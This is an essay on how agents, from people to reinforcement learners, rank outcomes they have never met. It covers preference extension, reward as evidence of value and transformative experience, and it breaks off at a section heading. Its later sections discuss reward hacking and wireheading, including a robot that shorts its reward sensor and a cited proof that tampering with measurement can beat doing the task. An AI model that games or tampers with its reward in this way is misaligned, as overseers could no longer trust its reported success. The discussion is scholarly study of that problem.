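# Learning Preferences over Unfamiliar Outcomes from Experience

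## Why known preferences do not settle new ones

To have a preference is to rank one possible outcome above another. People, animals and learning machines all do this, but they have encountered only a small share of the outcomes they may one day have to rank. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives an example in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had the chance to show it by, say, running away from one. He is just as sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he does not know, would not want a scorpion in their bedroom tonight either.

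Almost everyone would agree with him on both counts, but it is hard to say what justifies their agreement. A lifetime of preferences about food, music and taxes includes none about scorpions. An agent needs some way to extend its preferences from outcomes it has ranked to outcomes it has not. It could rely on similarity, habit, knowledge of causes or bodily needs, but these rest on different assumptions and fail in different cases.

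### The value generalisation problem

De Font-Reaulx writes a value as a pair ⟨o, v⟩, where o is an outcome and v is a number representing how a person would judge that outcome if it came about. Because the judgment is conditional, people can value things they have never thought of. V is the set of all of a person's pairs, and S is the subset that the person manages to communicate, in words or by behaviour.

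Even if an observer's model of the person, V′, is right about everything in S, that does not determine the value of any outcome outside S. Two models can both predict that Ben likes tuna and hates anchovies, while one values the scorpion at −50 and the other at +50, and both fit everything Ben has ever done. The value generalisation problem is how to use outcomes for which there is some direct evidence to predict the value of outcomes for which there is none.

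It would be an easy problem if human values came down to one principle. If people valued things exactly in proportion to pleasure and pain, an observer would only need to estimate the pleasure and pain. But people value fast cars, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and no common denominator is obvious. (De Font-Reaulx himself thinks that the mess has an underlying order, which comes from what people believe about causes.)

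Spotify uses statistics to predict quite well whether a listener will enjoy an unfamiliar band, based on the listener's history and everyone else's. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this approach scales, because many values depend on personal circumstances for which the population holds no reliable precedent, and some outcomes, such as a new technology or a new sort of catastrophe, have no earlier instances. But whether an outcome has a precedent depends on how it is described. A scorpion in the bedroom may be unprecedented as a scorpion, but as a venomous animal near bare feet it is similar to a wasp. A statistical method can handle the new case if someone has already chosen descriptions under which it resembles old ones, so its predictions depend heavily on that choice.

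The problem also grows with the range of outcomes an agent can affect. A system that picks the next song needs the right values only for songs, but one that could affect almost anything would need them for almost everything, including far-fetched disasters.

### Outcomes, rewards and world models

An *outcome* is a way things could turn out that an agent can rank against others. De Font-Reaulx treats it formally as a set of fully specified possible worlds. For example, the outcome that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is the set of all worlds where the tower is in Rome, however else those worlds differ.

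A *preference ordering* is a ranking of outcomes, such as coffee above tea and tea above water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006, revised 2022) describes the two properties that theorists most often require of such an ordering, completeness and transitivity. An ordering is complete if it compares every pair of outcomes. It is transitive if, for example, ranking coffee above tea and tea above water implies ranking coffee above water. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The three drinks could be assigned 3, 2 and 1, or 90, 12 and 0, because these numbers represent only the order. Numbers that also measure how much more the agent wants coffee than tea require further assumptions, usually about choices between lotteries.

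Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, has its own vocabulary. A *reward signal* is the immediate number from which such an agent updates its estimates. A *value function* is an estimate of the total future reward that follows from a state. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates both with a mouse that hears a sound, s, and then receives cheese, s′, with a reward r of 1. The mouse's estimate for the sound moves by the error

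δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s),

which is the reward received plus the value of the new state, minus what the mouse expected. If it expected nothing from the sound, and nothing further follows the cheese, δ is 1 and the sound now has a value of 1. The sound itself has never fed anybody. De Font-Reaulx separates both quantities from *basic value*, which is what the agent ultimately pursues and for which a reward signal may be only evidence. Someone who wants a donut, reads "600 calories" and wants it less has revised a value without a new taste of anything.

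A *world model* is an agent's representation of what causes what and with what probability. Miriam, another of de Font-Reaulx's characters, gets a flu shot because in her world model the shot lowers her chance of catching flu. A utility function can record that she ranks being vaccinated and being free of flu highly, but not that she ranks the first highly because it makes the second more likely.

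### Counting the rankings that remain

A known ranking can leave open many ways to rank new outcomes. If an agent has ranked five outcomes strictly, without ties, and now faces three new ones, the first can go in any of six places: above the top, below the bottom, or in one of the four gaps between. The ranking then has six outcomes, so the second new one can go in any of seven places and the third in any of eight. This gives 6 × 7 × 8 = 336 possible rankings. In general, there are (n + k)!/n! ways to add k new outcomes to a strict ranking of n.

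Mathematicians call these completed rankings linear extensions. *Optimizing Linear Extensions* (2009) gives the result for a single step, where a chain of n − 1 elements and one loose element have n linear extensions. *Some results on counting linearizations of posets* (2018) has a formula for merging several chains, which gives the whole product at once as 8!/(5! × 1! × 1! × 1!).

Each of the 336 rankings is complete and transitive and keeps all of the agent's old preferences, so consistency rules out none of them. A new outcome ranks first in 126 of them, so the known preferences can leave open which outcome the agent would choose, as well as how it would order the rest. If the agent may also be indifferent between outcomes, the number of possible rankings rises to 1,763. With ten known outcomes, ten new ones and no ties, it exceeds 670 billion.

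These figures can make the problem look larger than it is, because an agent rarely needs a full ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who knows that she prefers A to four other objects can choose A without ranking the four. The 336 rankings also aren't equally plausible, since most of those that put the scorpion on top are absurd. But recognizing that they are absurd takes knowledge about scorpions, bodies or people, which the five old rankings don't provide. The count shows only that the agent needs some such knowledge.

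The agent has made none of the direct comparisons that would place the three newcomers in its ranking, though nine well-chosen ones are always enough. If it learns that a newcomer beats its second-best outcome, for example, transitivity places the newcomer above the third, fourth and fifth as well.

The five ranked outcomes and the three loose ones can be put into a complete ranking that keeps the known preferences, but this does not settle which complete ranking is right. Together, the eight outcomes form a partial order, a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs uncompared. Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, proved that every partial order extends to a total one, which compares every pair. The central step is to put x above y for two uncompared outcomes x and y, then restore transitivity by placing x and everything above it over y and everything below it. This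 creates no contradiction, and with finitely many outcomes one can repeat the step until no uncompared pair is left. (Infinite sets need a form of the axiom of choice.) Zeller and Stevens (2025), in *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem*, formalised a more general version that also covers rankings with ties.

So old preferences never prevent an agent from having a complete ordering. The proof doesn't help the agent find the right one, however, because putting y above x would have worked equally well. In *Partially Ordered Sets*, Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller describe the reverse construction, in which several numerical rankings define a partial order that keeps only the comparisons on which they all agree. Applying this construction to the 336 rankings gives exactly the ten comparisons among the five old outcomes and none involving the new ones.

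Economists can infer more preferences by making stronger assumptions. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes two assumptions about bundles of goods that let an observer infer many rankings from a few observations. If preferences are monotone, the agent always prefers more of a good, other things equal. If they are homothetic, an agent who is indifferent between two bundles remains indifferent when both are scaled by the same factor. For example, someone indifferent between two apples and three pears is also indifferent between four apples and six pears. These inferences can fail when the assumption is false, as the last one does for a person who can eat six pears before they rot but not four apples.

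### Three ways for an outcome to be unfamiliar

Some novel outcomes are *new combinations of known properties*. A ranking of the properties settles only some comparisons between the combinations, even when the properties don't interact. For example, a diner who ranks soup above curry, curry above salad, and salad above porridge may have to choose between two-course meals. If no dish spoils or improves another, soup with curry beats salad with porridge, and soup with salad beats curry with porridge. But the ranking doesn't settle the choice between soup with porridge and curry with salad, because the first meal has both the best dish and the worst.

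A familiar outcome can also return in *changed circumstances*. Rats normally dislike the taste of intense salt, but when they are short of salt they come to want and like it. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Kaj Sotala, 2016) reports experiments by Tindell and colleagues in which the wanting appeared before the rats had tasted salt in their deprived state. No past experience of salt had been good, so a rat that only averaged its memories would have avoided it. Changed circumstances are in one respect worse than novelty, because they may also change the ranking of known outcomes. The figure of 336 holds only if the order of the five known outcomes is fixed. If new facts can change that order too, all 40,320 orderings of eight outcomes are possible again.

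The hardest cases are outcomes that the agent's concepts do not fit. Sotala gives an example from American property law. A landowner traditionally controlled the ground and everything above it, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". Taken literally, this concept still applied after aeroplanes were invented, but it made every transcontinental flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Owners who had never had reason to separate their land from the sky far above it had never ranked owning one without the other. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues more generally that some of what agents value lies in how they divide up the possibilities, and not only in the values they attach to the results. If so, the counting argument skips a step, because it assumes a list of distinct outcomes.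 Stuart Armstrong's term "model splintering" covers cases in which the features that define a goal stop occurring together.

### Sotala's complaint about utility functions

Sotala uses the airspace case to argue against defining human values as utility functions. Economists treat a preference as a function from the state of the agent and the world to a choice, without describing what happens in between. This lets them model behaviour without asking for reasons. But a learner that has only the preference "ownership should extend indefinitely upwards" cannot work out that owners lose little when an aeroplane passes over. Sotala objects that a utility function gives no way to generalise from existing values to new ones. A way to do this is the last of eight requirements in his earlier blog post, *Desiderata for a model of human values*.

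A commenter on that post accused him of attacking a straw man, without explaining how. One could defend the charge by pointing out that a utility function, by definition, covers every outcome in its domain, including new ones, and that it can be defined over properties or bodily needs. But this defense assumes that the whole function is already known. Knowing five of its values doesn't help a learner find the sixth, and a function over properties helps only because someone has added the properties.

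Sotala's alternative starts from the difference between reward and value. Suppose one state gives an organism a reward, and four other states each lead there by a single action. He argues that a successful organism should develop a common concept for those four, because they all lead to the same reward. He cites DeepMind's Atari-playing agent, whose internal representations placed game screens of similar value close together even when the screens looked different. He defines human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has previously received rewards, so that the person comes to value the concept and the situations it covers for their own sake. Affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feel of a concept, carries at least part of the value. It shifts with context, as with the rats, and it spreads to related concepts, so someone assaulted on a street may come to fear the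 thought of walking there.

A new situation then gets its value from the concepts it falls under. When a machine that is learning a person's values is unsure about a scenario, Sotala proposes that the machine estimate how much reward the person would receive from living in that scenario, and so how much they would come to value it.

People may come to value different things after living in a situation, and rewriting a person's brain could make almost any scenario rewarding. Sotala recognizes this danger and would apply the same test to the machine's own actions, asking whether the person's present values approve of the rewriting. He also concedes that his framework is not specific enough to make novel predictions. It is more useful as an account of what a utility function leaves out than as a tested method for supplying what is missing.

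### One's own ordering and someone else's

Sotala's machine and de Font-Reaulx's observer both try to predict another agent's values. An agent extending its own preference ordering has a different task and different evidence.

The observer works from behaviour, which is ambiguous even before any attempt to extend preferences to new outcomes. When Ben takes a can of anchovies from the shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, needs an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward to tell the two apart. Ben knows which can he meant to take, but an observer can misread S as well as go wrong in extending beyond it.

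A person's reactions can mislead him about his own values. The essay *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* describes someone's first encounter with escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. He feels disgust and lowers his estimate of how much he values the dish. Then he remembers that he is automatically averse to putting insects in his mouth, which makes the disgust weaker evidence about what he values, so he raises his estimate part of the way back.

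An agent can also gain by looking more closely at options it has so far valued as a whole. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, such refinement has positive expected value. For example, an agent might value a week at the coast at 5, then find that a quiet week there is worth 7 and a crowded one 3. The average is still 5, but the agent can now choose the quiet week.

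The two tasks also differ in whether there is an answer to find. There is one for De Font-Reaulx's observer, because V already contains the person's judgement of the scorpion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three possibilities for the agent itself. An incomplete ordering may have exactly one resolution, which reflection or new information would bring out. It may have several, in which case how the agent will come to rank the new outcome is undetermined. Or it may have none, as when someone cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Szpilrajn's theorem still guarantees a complete ranking that places one of these losses above the other, but the person may hold no such preference.

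## Treating value as an unknown quantity to be estimated

A novel outcome might have a value before the agent has any attitude to it, just as a suitcase has a weight before anyone lifts it. The agent would then extend its ordering by estimating that value from evidence. Its estimate wouldn't change the value and could be wrong, as a traveller is wrong if she guesses that a suitcase weighs ten kilos and it weighs twenty. The assumption that such a value exists is about the most general one an agent could start from, because it leaves open what the value depends on. For the same reason, it yields few rankings by itself.

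In his doctoral dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, De Font-Reaulx defends a version of this view that he calls *externalism about expected value maximization*. Standard theories of rationality hold that a rational agent does whatever scores best, in expectation, on some measure of value. They usually also assume that the agent's own preferences or desires determine what scores well. Externalism keeps only the first claim. Value still differs from weight in that estimates of it govern behaviour. Someone who concludes that a suitcase is heavy may or may not pick it up, but on this view someone who concludes that an outcome is valuable thereby has a motive to pursue it.

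### Rewards as evidence

De Font-Reaulx thinks that reward signals give evidence of value, as lifting a suitcase gives evidence of its weight. In standard reinforcement learning, reward instead both teaches the agent and is what the agent tries to accumulate. He doubts that anything in a human being could do both. Whatever teaches a brain should be simple enough for innate mechanisms to produce, like the response to sugar or to a burn. But people also try to raise happy children and prove Goldbach's conjecture, and they have no innate mechanism for detecting a proof.

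According to his *evidentialism about reward*, an agent learns from reward signals but pursues basic value. He compares this with vision, in which an object at some distance produces a retinal signal that the visual system uses to represent depth. The signal isn't the distance, and nobody thinks the purpose of seeing is to have retinal signals.

He presented the view in May 2026 at *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, held at UMass Amherst. A dissertation chapter, "Reward is Evidence of Value", develops it further, with the formal details in an appendix. His October 2025 CV (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) lists no published paper on it, so the view has probably had less outside scrutiny than its older rivals.

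In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ stands for a complete hypothesis about what is valuable. Each θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. One hypothesis, θ\*, is true, but the agent never observes it directly. After each step it receives an observation o, such as a reward signal, and it has a model of how probable that observation would be under each θ. It then revises its probability b(θ) for each hypothesis by Bayes' rule:

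b_new(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × b_old(θ).

The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The agent then estimates a value by averaging it over all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, suppose a mouse gives equal probability to two hypotheses, one on which cheese has a basic value of 1 and one on which it has a basic value of 0. A pleasant taste has a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. One pleasant taste raises the mouse's estimate for cheese from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. If the first hypothesis also implies that butter is good, the estimate for butter rises too, even though the mouse has never encountered butter. Such an agent can therefore estimate the value of novel outcomes if its hypotheses connect them to familiar ones. The theory doesn't specify which hypotheses the agent should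 start with.

Bayesian methods are also useful in ordinary reinforcement learning, the special case in which the signal always equals the basic value. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) treats the value of taking each action and then acting optimally as a random variable with a prior. It assumes that each reward is a mean plus zero-mean noise with a known distribution. A candidate set of action values therefore implies a mean reward for each action. If an action is worth 5 in the candidate set and the best action afterwards is worth 3 on average, the first action's mean reward must be 2. A reward of 2.1 supports that candidate, and a reward of −4 counts heavily against it. The inference works in much the same way as in evidentialism, but the method isn't evidentialist because its target is still the mean reward.

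### A simpler update, and its limits

It may seem unlikely that a mouse keeps probabilities over hypotheses about everything valuable. De Font-Reaulx argues that it doesn't have to. It can feed the observation o into the usual temporal-difference rule, in place of the reward:

V_new(s) = V_old(s) + α[o + γV_old(s′) − V_old(s)].

Here γ discounts later value, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one observation moves the estimate. De Font-Reaulx's simplest statement of the rule has no α, which amounts to a step size of 1. This works for a single exact reward, but smaller steps are needed when signals are noisy. Suppose the cheese is really worth 1 and three helpings produce signals of 1.4, 0.7 and 0.9. With α at 1, the estimate for the sound that precedes the cheese jumps to each new signal and never settles. With steps of 1, then ½, then ⅓, the estimate is the running average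 of the signals, which goes from 1.4 to 1.05 to 1.0.

Averaging helps only if the errors cancel. De Font-Reaulx's sufficient condition is that the signal be *conditionally unbiased* for one-step basic value:

E[o | s, a, s′, θ\*] = u_θ\*(s, a, s′).

In other words, for each kind of step, the signals must average out to the true basic value, however much they vary from one occasion to the next. He cites a 1992 convergence proof by Peter Dayan, on which the estimates then approach the true values under θ\*. The result assumes a table with a separate entry for every state, and proofs of this kind also need the agent to keep revisiting each state while its steps shrink suitably. (Strictly, the rule learns what states are worth given how the agent behaves, so it reaches the best achievable values only if the behaviour improves too.)

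Storing values in a table limits what the mouse can learn about novel outcomes. Tasting cheese changes the entry for the sound, and later the entries for whatever leads to the sound, but it doesn't change the entry for butter. A state that the mouse never visits keeps its initial value, so the convergence result only covers familiar states. To estimate the value of butter from its experience with cheese, the mouse would need a reason to think the two values are related, which the table doesn't provide.

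### What the assumption yields alone

Suppose an agent faces a hundred unseen outcomes and its prior treats them all alike, so that swapping the names of any two would leave every probability unchanged. The outcomes must then all have the same expected value, since any reason to rate one higher would apply equally to the others. The agent has an estimate for every outcome, but the estimates give it no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

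Evidence can break the tie, but only with help. Take a person who has tasted a lychee once and has never tried a rambutan (a similar fruit) or a night on a sleeper train. Before the lychee, she gave all three outcomes normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The lychee produced a reward signal of 1, and she knows that such signals carry noise with a variance of 1. She also believes that the values of lychees and rambutans have a correlation of 0.6, and that sleeper trains are unrelated to either. Her new estimate for each outcome is

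[Cov(value of the outcome, signal) / Var(signal)] × signal.

The variance of the signal is 2, with 1 from real differences in value and 1 from noise. The estimate is therefore 1/2 = 0.5 for the lychee and 0.6/2 = 0.3 for the rambutan, and it stays at 0 for the train.

| Outcome | Correlation with lychee | Estimate after one signal of 1 | Remaining variance | Estimate after endless signals averaging 1 | Remaining variance |
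|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lychee | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Rambutan | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Sleeper train | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

She now ranks a rambutan above a night on the train without having tried either. This ranking depends on both how the lychee tasted and the correlation she assumes between the two fruits. If she had put that correlation at −0.6, the same taste would have given the rambutan −0.3 and placed it below the train. If she had thought that sleeper trains also had a correlation of 0.6 with lychees, the two untried outcomes would have tied at 0.3. So when two untried outcomes have equal prior means, she can rank one above the other only if their correlations with the lychee differ.

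To check whether 0.6 was the right figure, she would have to try the rambutan or rely on experience of other pairs that she takes to be relevantly similar, most obviously because they share properties. She could never check it by eating more lychees. Her ranking is also quite tentative. On her own figures, there is only about a 59 percent chance that the rambutan is better than the train, and eating an endless supply of lychees would raise that to 68 percent.

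If she expected trying the rambutan to raise her estimate above 0.3, she should already have a higher estimate. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* formalizes this as the "refinement reflection principle", which requires an agent's current valuation of an option to equal the valuation it expects to have after more careful consideration. A Bayesian who updates on new evidence automatically satisfies a version of this principle. However, she would also satisfy it with a correlation of −0.6, so the principle doesn't determine which estimate she should trust.

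### Two other accounts of reward

De Font-Reaulx's view has two main rivals, both of which keep the idea that the agent pursues reward. The first, *nativism*, is the view that reward consists of innate signals from primary reinforcers such as high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. A $20 bill gets its value from the rewards it predicts. Nativism suits temporal-difference learning very well because the signals are simple and their triggers stay the same. A novel outcome has value to the extent that it leads to more of those signals.

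De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism makes science, love and greatness mere means to food, sex and avoiding injury, just as psychological hedonism makes them mere means to pleasure. Nativism also implies that the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produced the signal. People generally regard such behaviour, including compulsive doomscrolling, as a problem, and can sometimes resist it on reflection.

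In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield raise a different difficulty, which they call the reward paradox. A program that learns to play Ms. Pac-Man receives its points through a dedicated channel, but an animal has no such channel. It receives the taste of an apple as a sensory observation like any other, so it has to infer the value itself. They accept that animals evolved mechanisms for needs such as hunger and fatigue. But a hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. A theorist could treat hunger as part of the agent's environment, but moods and moral attitudes are harder to treat that way.

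A more flexible nativism might answer some of these objections. Sripada's talk at the same symposium, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, proposes that people have an innate "attachment basis". A child who enjoys displays of athleticism and his father's company may become attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, and the team itself then becomes a source of reward signals. This much weakens the charge of reductionism, because the fan no longer has to want the Lions to win for the sake of calories. It is less effective against the button objection, unless the fan cares about the team and not about the signals, in which case the view is close to evidentialism.

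Juechems and Summerfield prefer a goal-based view. In this view, people have setpoints, or desired states, for temperature and hydration but also for things like financial stability and professional status. Reward is the reduction in distance to a setpoint. A student who wants to become a lawyer can value law school because it brings her closer to that goal, and studying because it brings her closer to law school, without searching through every possible future for the most rewarding one. This extends her preferences to a novel outcome, since she has never been to law school.

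Some evidence supports the view. Taxi drivers often go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even when customers are plentiful. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, participants collected lions and elephants for a virtual zoo and earned money according to the lower tally. Their choices depended about equally on the existing imbalance and on the animals on offer. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that neuroscientists associate with valuation, tracked how much a choice corrected the imbalance. But the payment rule rewarded balance, so people who only wanted money would have had reason to behave in much the same way. Juechems and Summerfield say that the conversion into money may limit what one can conclude.

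The difficulty is explaining where goals come from. If people choose goals for the reward they expect, and reward is progress towards goals, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield recognise this. They suggest that basic needs might generate simple goals, which in turn generate more complex ones, and that friends and advertisers supply others, but they admit that "we do not know how goals are computed". De Font-Reaulx argues that the problem leads to a regress, because an agent that learns a goal must already have a target to learn by, and goals were supposed to provide that target. He also objects that a wish to prove Goldbach's conjecture and a response to calories play very different roles in the mind.

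The regress seems the more serious objection, at least for novel outcomes. Once the student wants to be a lawyer, she can rank law schools she has never seen. But the account gives her no way to rank being a lawyer against being a nurse when she has been neither. For an evidentialist, the values of the two careers are estimates of the same quantity, and the target she learns by never changes. Oddly, this means that nothing has terminal or instrumental value "full stop", because every motive tracks expected basic value. A critic could call that reductionism again, with basic value in place of calories. De Font-Reaulx could answer that a child's happiness is one of the things that may have basic value, not a means to it in the way a ticket is a means to a concert.

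Sripada's talk may pose a harder challenge, although his subject is moral responsibility. He argues that an agent cannot learn its reward function, because the reward function sets the standard for whether learning succeeds. He considers an analogy with Bayesians, who can start from different priors and converge on the truth with enough evidence. Agents with different reward functions might similarly converge on the correct aims. Sripada thinks the analogy fails because a Bayesian's credences correspond to a reinforcement learner's value estimates, which also change with learning. The reward function corresponds to accuracy, the standard for judging credences, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

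De Font-Reaulx can accept most of Sripada's challenge, since his own theory also treats basic value as fixed. But the challenge shows how much an evidentialist agent needs before it can learn anything. The agent starts with a model of what signals indicate about value, P(o | s, a, s′, θ), and if that model is wrong, it will misread every signal the model applies to. The agent could learn the model too, but it would then need prior assumptions about models.

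De Font-Reaulx and Sripada both assume that brains compute values. Some neuroscientists question this, and think an animal may often learn directly which action to take. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) reply in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that supposedly value-free learning methods still involve value.

### Estimates of what?

De Font-Reaulx treats basic value as a functional quantity, a scalar defined by its role in the mind, which regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He is answering the objection that if agents estimate value as they estimate weight, it seems there must be something for them to be right about. Many philosophers doubt that the world contains any such property, and a theory of motivation shouldn't have to depend on it. In his example, a man called Kurt optimises for holiness, and an observer could explain everything Kurt does by what he takes to be holy,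 even if nothing is holy. Pollock's *Evaluative Cognition* similarly studies the epistemology and cognitive science of value and leaves aside its metaphysics.

The reply seems right as psychology, but it is less satisfying as an account of which ordering of novel outcomes is correct. According to the convergence results, an agent's estimates will approach the true values under θ\*, but if there is no such thing as holiness, it is unclear what Kurt's estimates could approach. He can still start from a prior, update it consistently, and rank a pilgrimage he has never made above a fast he has never kept, but nothing outside his own mind would make that ordering right or wrong. The same may be true of someone who has to compare the loss of the pyramids with the loss of the giant panda. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything in the world makes a person's estimates accurate as a further question.

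### When the signals mislead

Even if there is a true value, the signals may not match it. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal is sugar. Suppose a pastry is worth −1, all things considered, but its sweetness produces signals that average 2. The temporal-difference estimate will converge on 2, and each further pastry will make the agent more confident in the wrong number. The error also spreads to food the agent has never eaten. If the agent starts from the same kind of prior as the lychee-eater and gives an unfamiliar ice cream a correlation of 0.6 with the pastry, it will estimate the ice cream's value at 1.2, whereas accurate signals would have led to an estimate of −0.6.

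Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that an agent can't, in general, discover such errors and correct for them. In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and an unknown corruption function turns this into the reward the agent observes. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

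Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 when it bakes cakes. Perhaps the shower reading is corrupt, and the shower is really worth 0 and the cakes 0.6. In the mirror image of this hypothesis, the cake reading is corrupt, and the shower is worth 1 and the cakes only 0.4. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the robot cannot tell them apart by showering or baking more, but it should bake under the first and shower under the second. Everitt and colleagues show that every hypothesis has a mirror image of this kind, and that the true rewards a strategy earns under the two always add up to the same total, so a strategy that does well under one does badly under the other. They measure performance by regret, the shortfall from the best strategy, and show that any strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy available.

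The theorem allows every conceivable form of corruption, so Everitt and colleagues also try more favorable assumptions, under which some states are certainly free of corruption, only a limited number of the others are corrupt, high rewards are common and the environment contains no traps. They find that a Bayesian agent that tries to compensate for corruption can still have nearly the maximum regret. Richer data, such as evidence from watching a human supervisor, can help. The "600 calories" label helps the person who wants a donut for much the same reason, since it doesn't depend on how the donut tastes.

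She still has to trust the label more than her sense of taste, and to believe that calories matter. De Font-Reaulx suggests that evolution has plausibly tuned people to interpret their signals in ways that steer them towards what is good for them. If so, the signals are probably most reliable for the kinds of things human ancestors met regularly, like ripe fruit and broken bones, and less reliable for many novel outcomes.

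### Wireheading

An agent can also mislead itself on purpose by wireheading, which means manipulating its own reward signal instead of achieving what the signal is supposed to indicate. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the exploitation of a badly specified reward. In one well-known example of reward hacking, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race. The game counted the hits correctly, but the fault was in rewarding them. A wireheading agent would instead interfere with the counter. The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward does better by tampering with the measurement than by doing the task.

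De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational evidentialist agent wouldn't wirehead, because that would mean deliberately producing misleading evidence about its own target. He compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. If the lychee-eater knows that her signal of 1 came from an electrode, all three of her estimates should stay at 0.

This only works if she does know. The robot in the shower doesn't, and it doesn't intend to tamper with anything. The two ways of updating that de Font-Reaulx describes also differ here. A Bayesian agent can include the electrode in its model and disregard the signal, but the temporal-difference rule can't use that knowledge and will raise the value of whatever preceded the current. Compulsive scrollers may be in roughly this position, since they often know where the reward comes from and keep scrolling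 anyway.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) suggests that treating reward as evidence is not enough to remove an agent's incentive to wirehead. It describes a variant of Daniel Dewey's value learners that uses its reward signal to infer an unknown true utility function, whereas a machine in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gets its evidence from a person's actions. The proposal adds the condition that the agent's actions should not alter its belief about the true utility function. This condition comes from Stuart Armstrong's principle of "conservation of expected ethics" and makes most sense as a limit on expected change, since a ban on all change would forbid the agent from tasting something to find out whether it was good. The agent may therefore act to learn what is valuable, but it may not choose an action because it expects the resulting evidence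 to be favorable.

The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives another reason why an agent might not wirehead. A person who foresees what a drug would do to them can decline to try it, and their brain then never receives the reward that would have taught them to want it. The essay argues that reward therefore need not become an agent's goal, even though some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the policy with the most reward. Unlike de Font-Reaulx's argument, this one doesn't require the agent to regard reward as evidence of anything, but the agent must have sensible values before it encounters the drug and apply them to an experience it has never had.

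### Experiences that one has to have first

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that some decisions require people to estimate the value of unfamiliar outcomes, and that people can't make these decisions in the way they would like to. Friedman (2015) lays out Paul's argument in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person something she couldn't have learned without having it, such as how a new fruit tastes or what it is like to have a child. Paul holds that preferences between outcomes are rational only if they rest on information about those outcomes. People normally get this information by imagining each outcome and how it would feel. They can't do that properly for a new kind of experience, so they can't choose rationally in the normal way. They could rely on statistics or other people's reports, but Paul believes this would make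 the choice inauthentic and alienate them from it.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that people can be uncertain about their own utilities just as they can be uncertain about the weather. Someone who has never eaten durian might think it 70 percent likely that she would value it at 6 and 30 percent likely that she would value it at −4. Its expected utility is then 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4, or 3, so she can conclude without imagining the taste that she should prefer durian to a mango she values at 2.

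Friedman makes a related point using the example of a shark attack. Paul allows that a person can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark, even if this has never happened to him. He might feel ecstasy instead of agony, but nobody takes that possibility seriously, and Friedman asks why the corresponding doubts about parenthood should count for so much more. Prospective parents have met many children and talked to many parents. They also have reasons that have little to do with how parenthood feels, such as whether they can afford it. Ordinary decision theory doesn't require preferences to rest on complete information, so in her view the bad result comes from Paul's extra requirements.

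Friedman and Pettigrew seem right that uncertainty about an experience doesn't prevent a rational preference about it. But the diner needs a basis for the 70 percent. If she gets it from other people who have tried durian, she is assuming that her tastes resemble theirs. If she has no idea, and thinks any degree of pleasure exactly as likely as the same degree of disgust, the durian's expected value is 0, as is that of every other outcome she is ignorant of in the same way. In the lychee example, Paul's point corresponds to the variance of 0.64 that remains for the rambutan after any number of lychees. The shark is an easier case because everyone has been in pain, and judging a mauling from that experience takes only a very modest assumption.

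Paul also discusses *personally transformative* experiences, which change a person's core preferences. For example, a woman who put her career first may no longer do so after having a child. For de Font-Reaulx, the target of her motivation is the same as before, so she may simply have learned more about what has basic value. But she may instead have become worse at judging it, as people do when they become addicted, and she might feel equally sure of her new priorities either way. Like the robot in the shower, she can't tell from the signals alone which has happened. To decide beforehand whether to have the child, she needs a view about whether to trust her current judgement or her later one.

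## Deriving an ordering from past choices and familiar experiences

Someone who has eaten in restaurants for twenty years has a long record of what she ordered and what else was on the menu. She could rank dishes from that record alone, without assuming that her enjoyment of each dish is evidence of its hidden value. This requires weaker assumptions than estimating basic value, and it needs no reward signal. But the record covers only her past experiences, and she also needs to rank outcomes she hasn't experienced.

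### Counting what was acceptable

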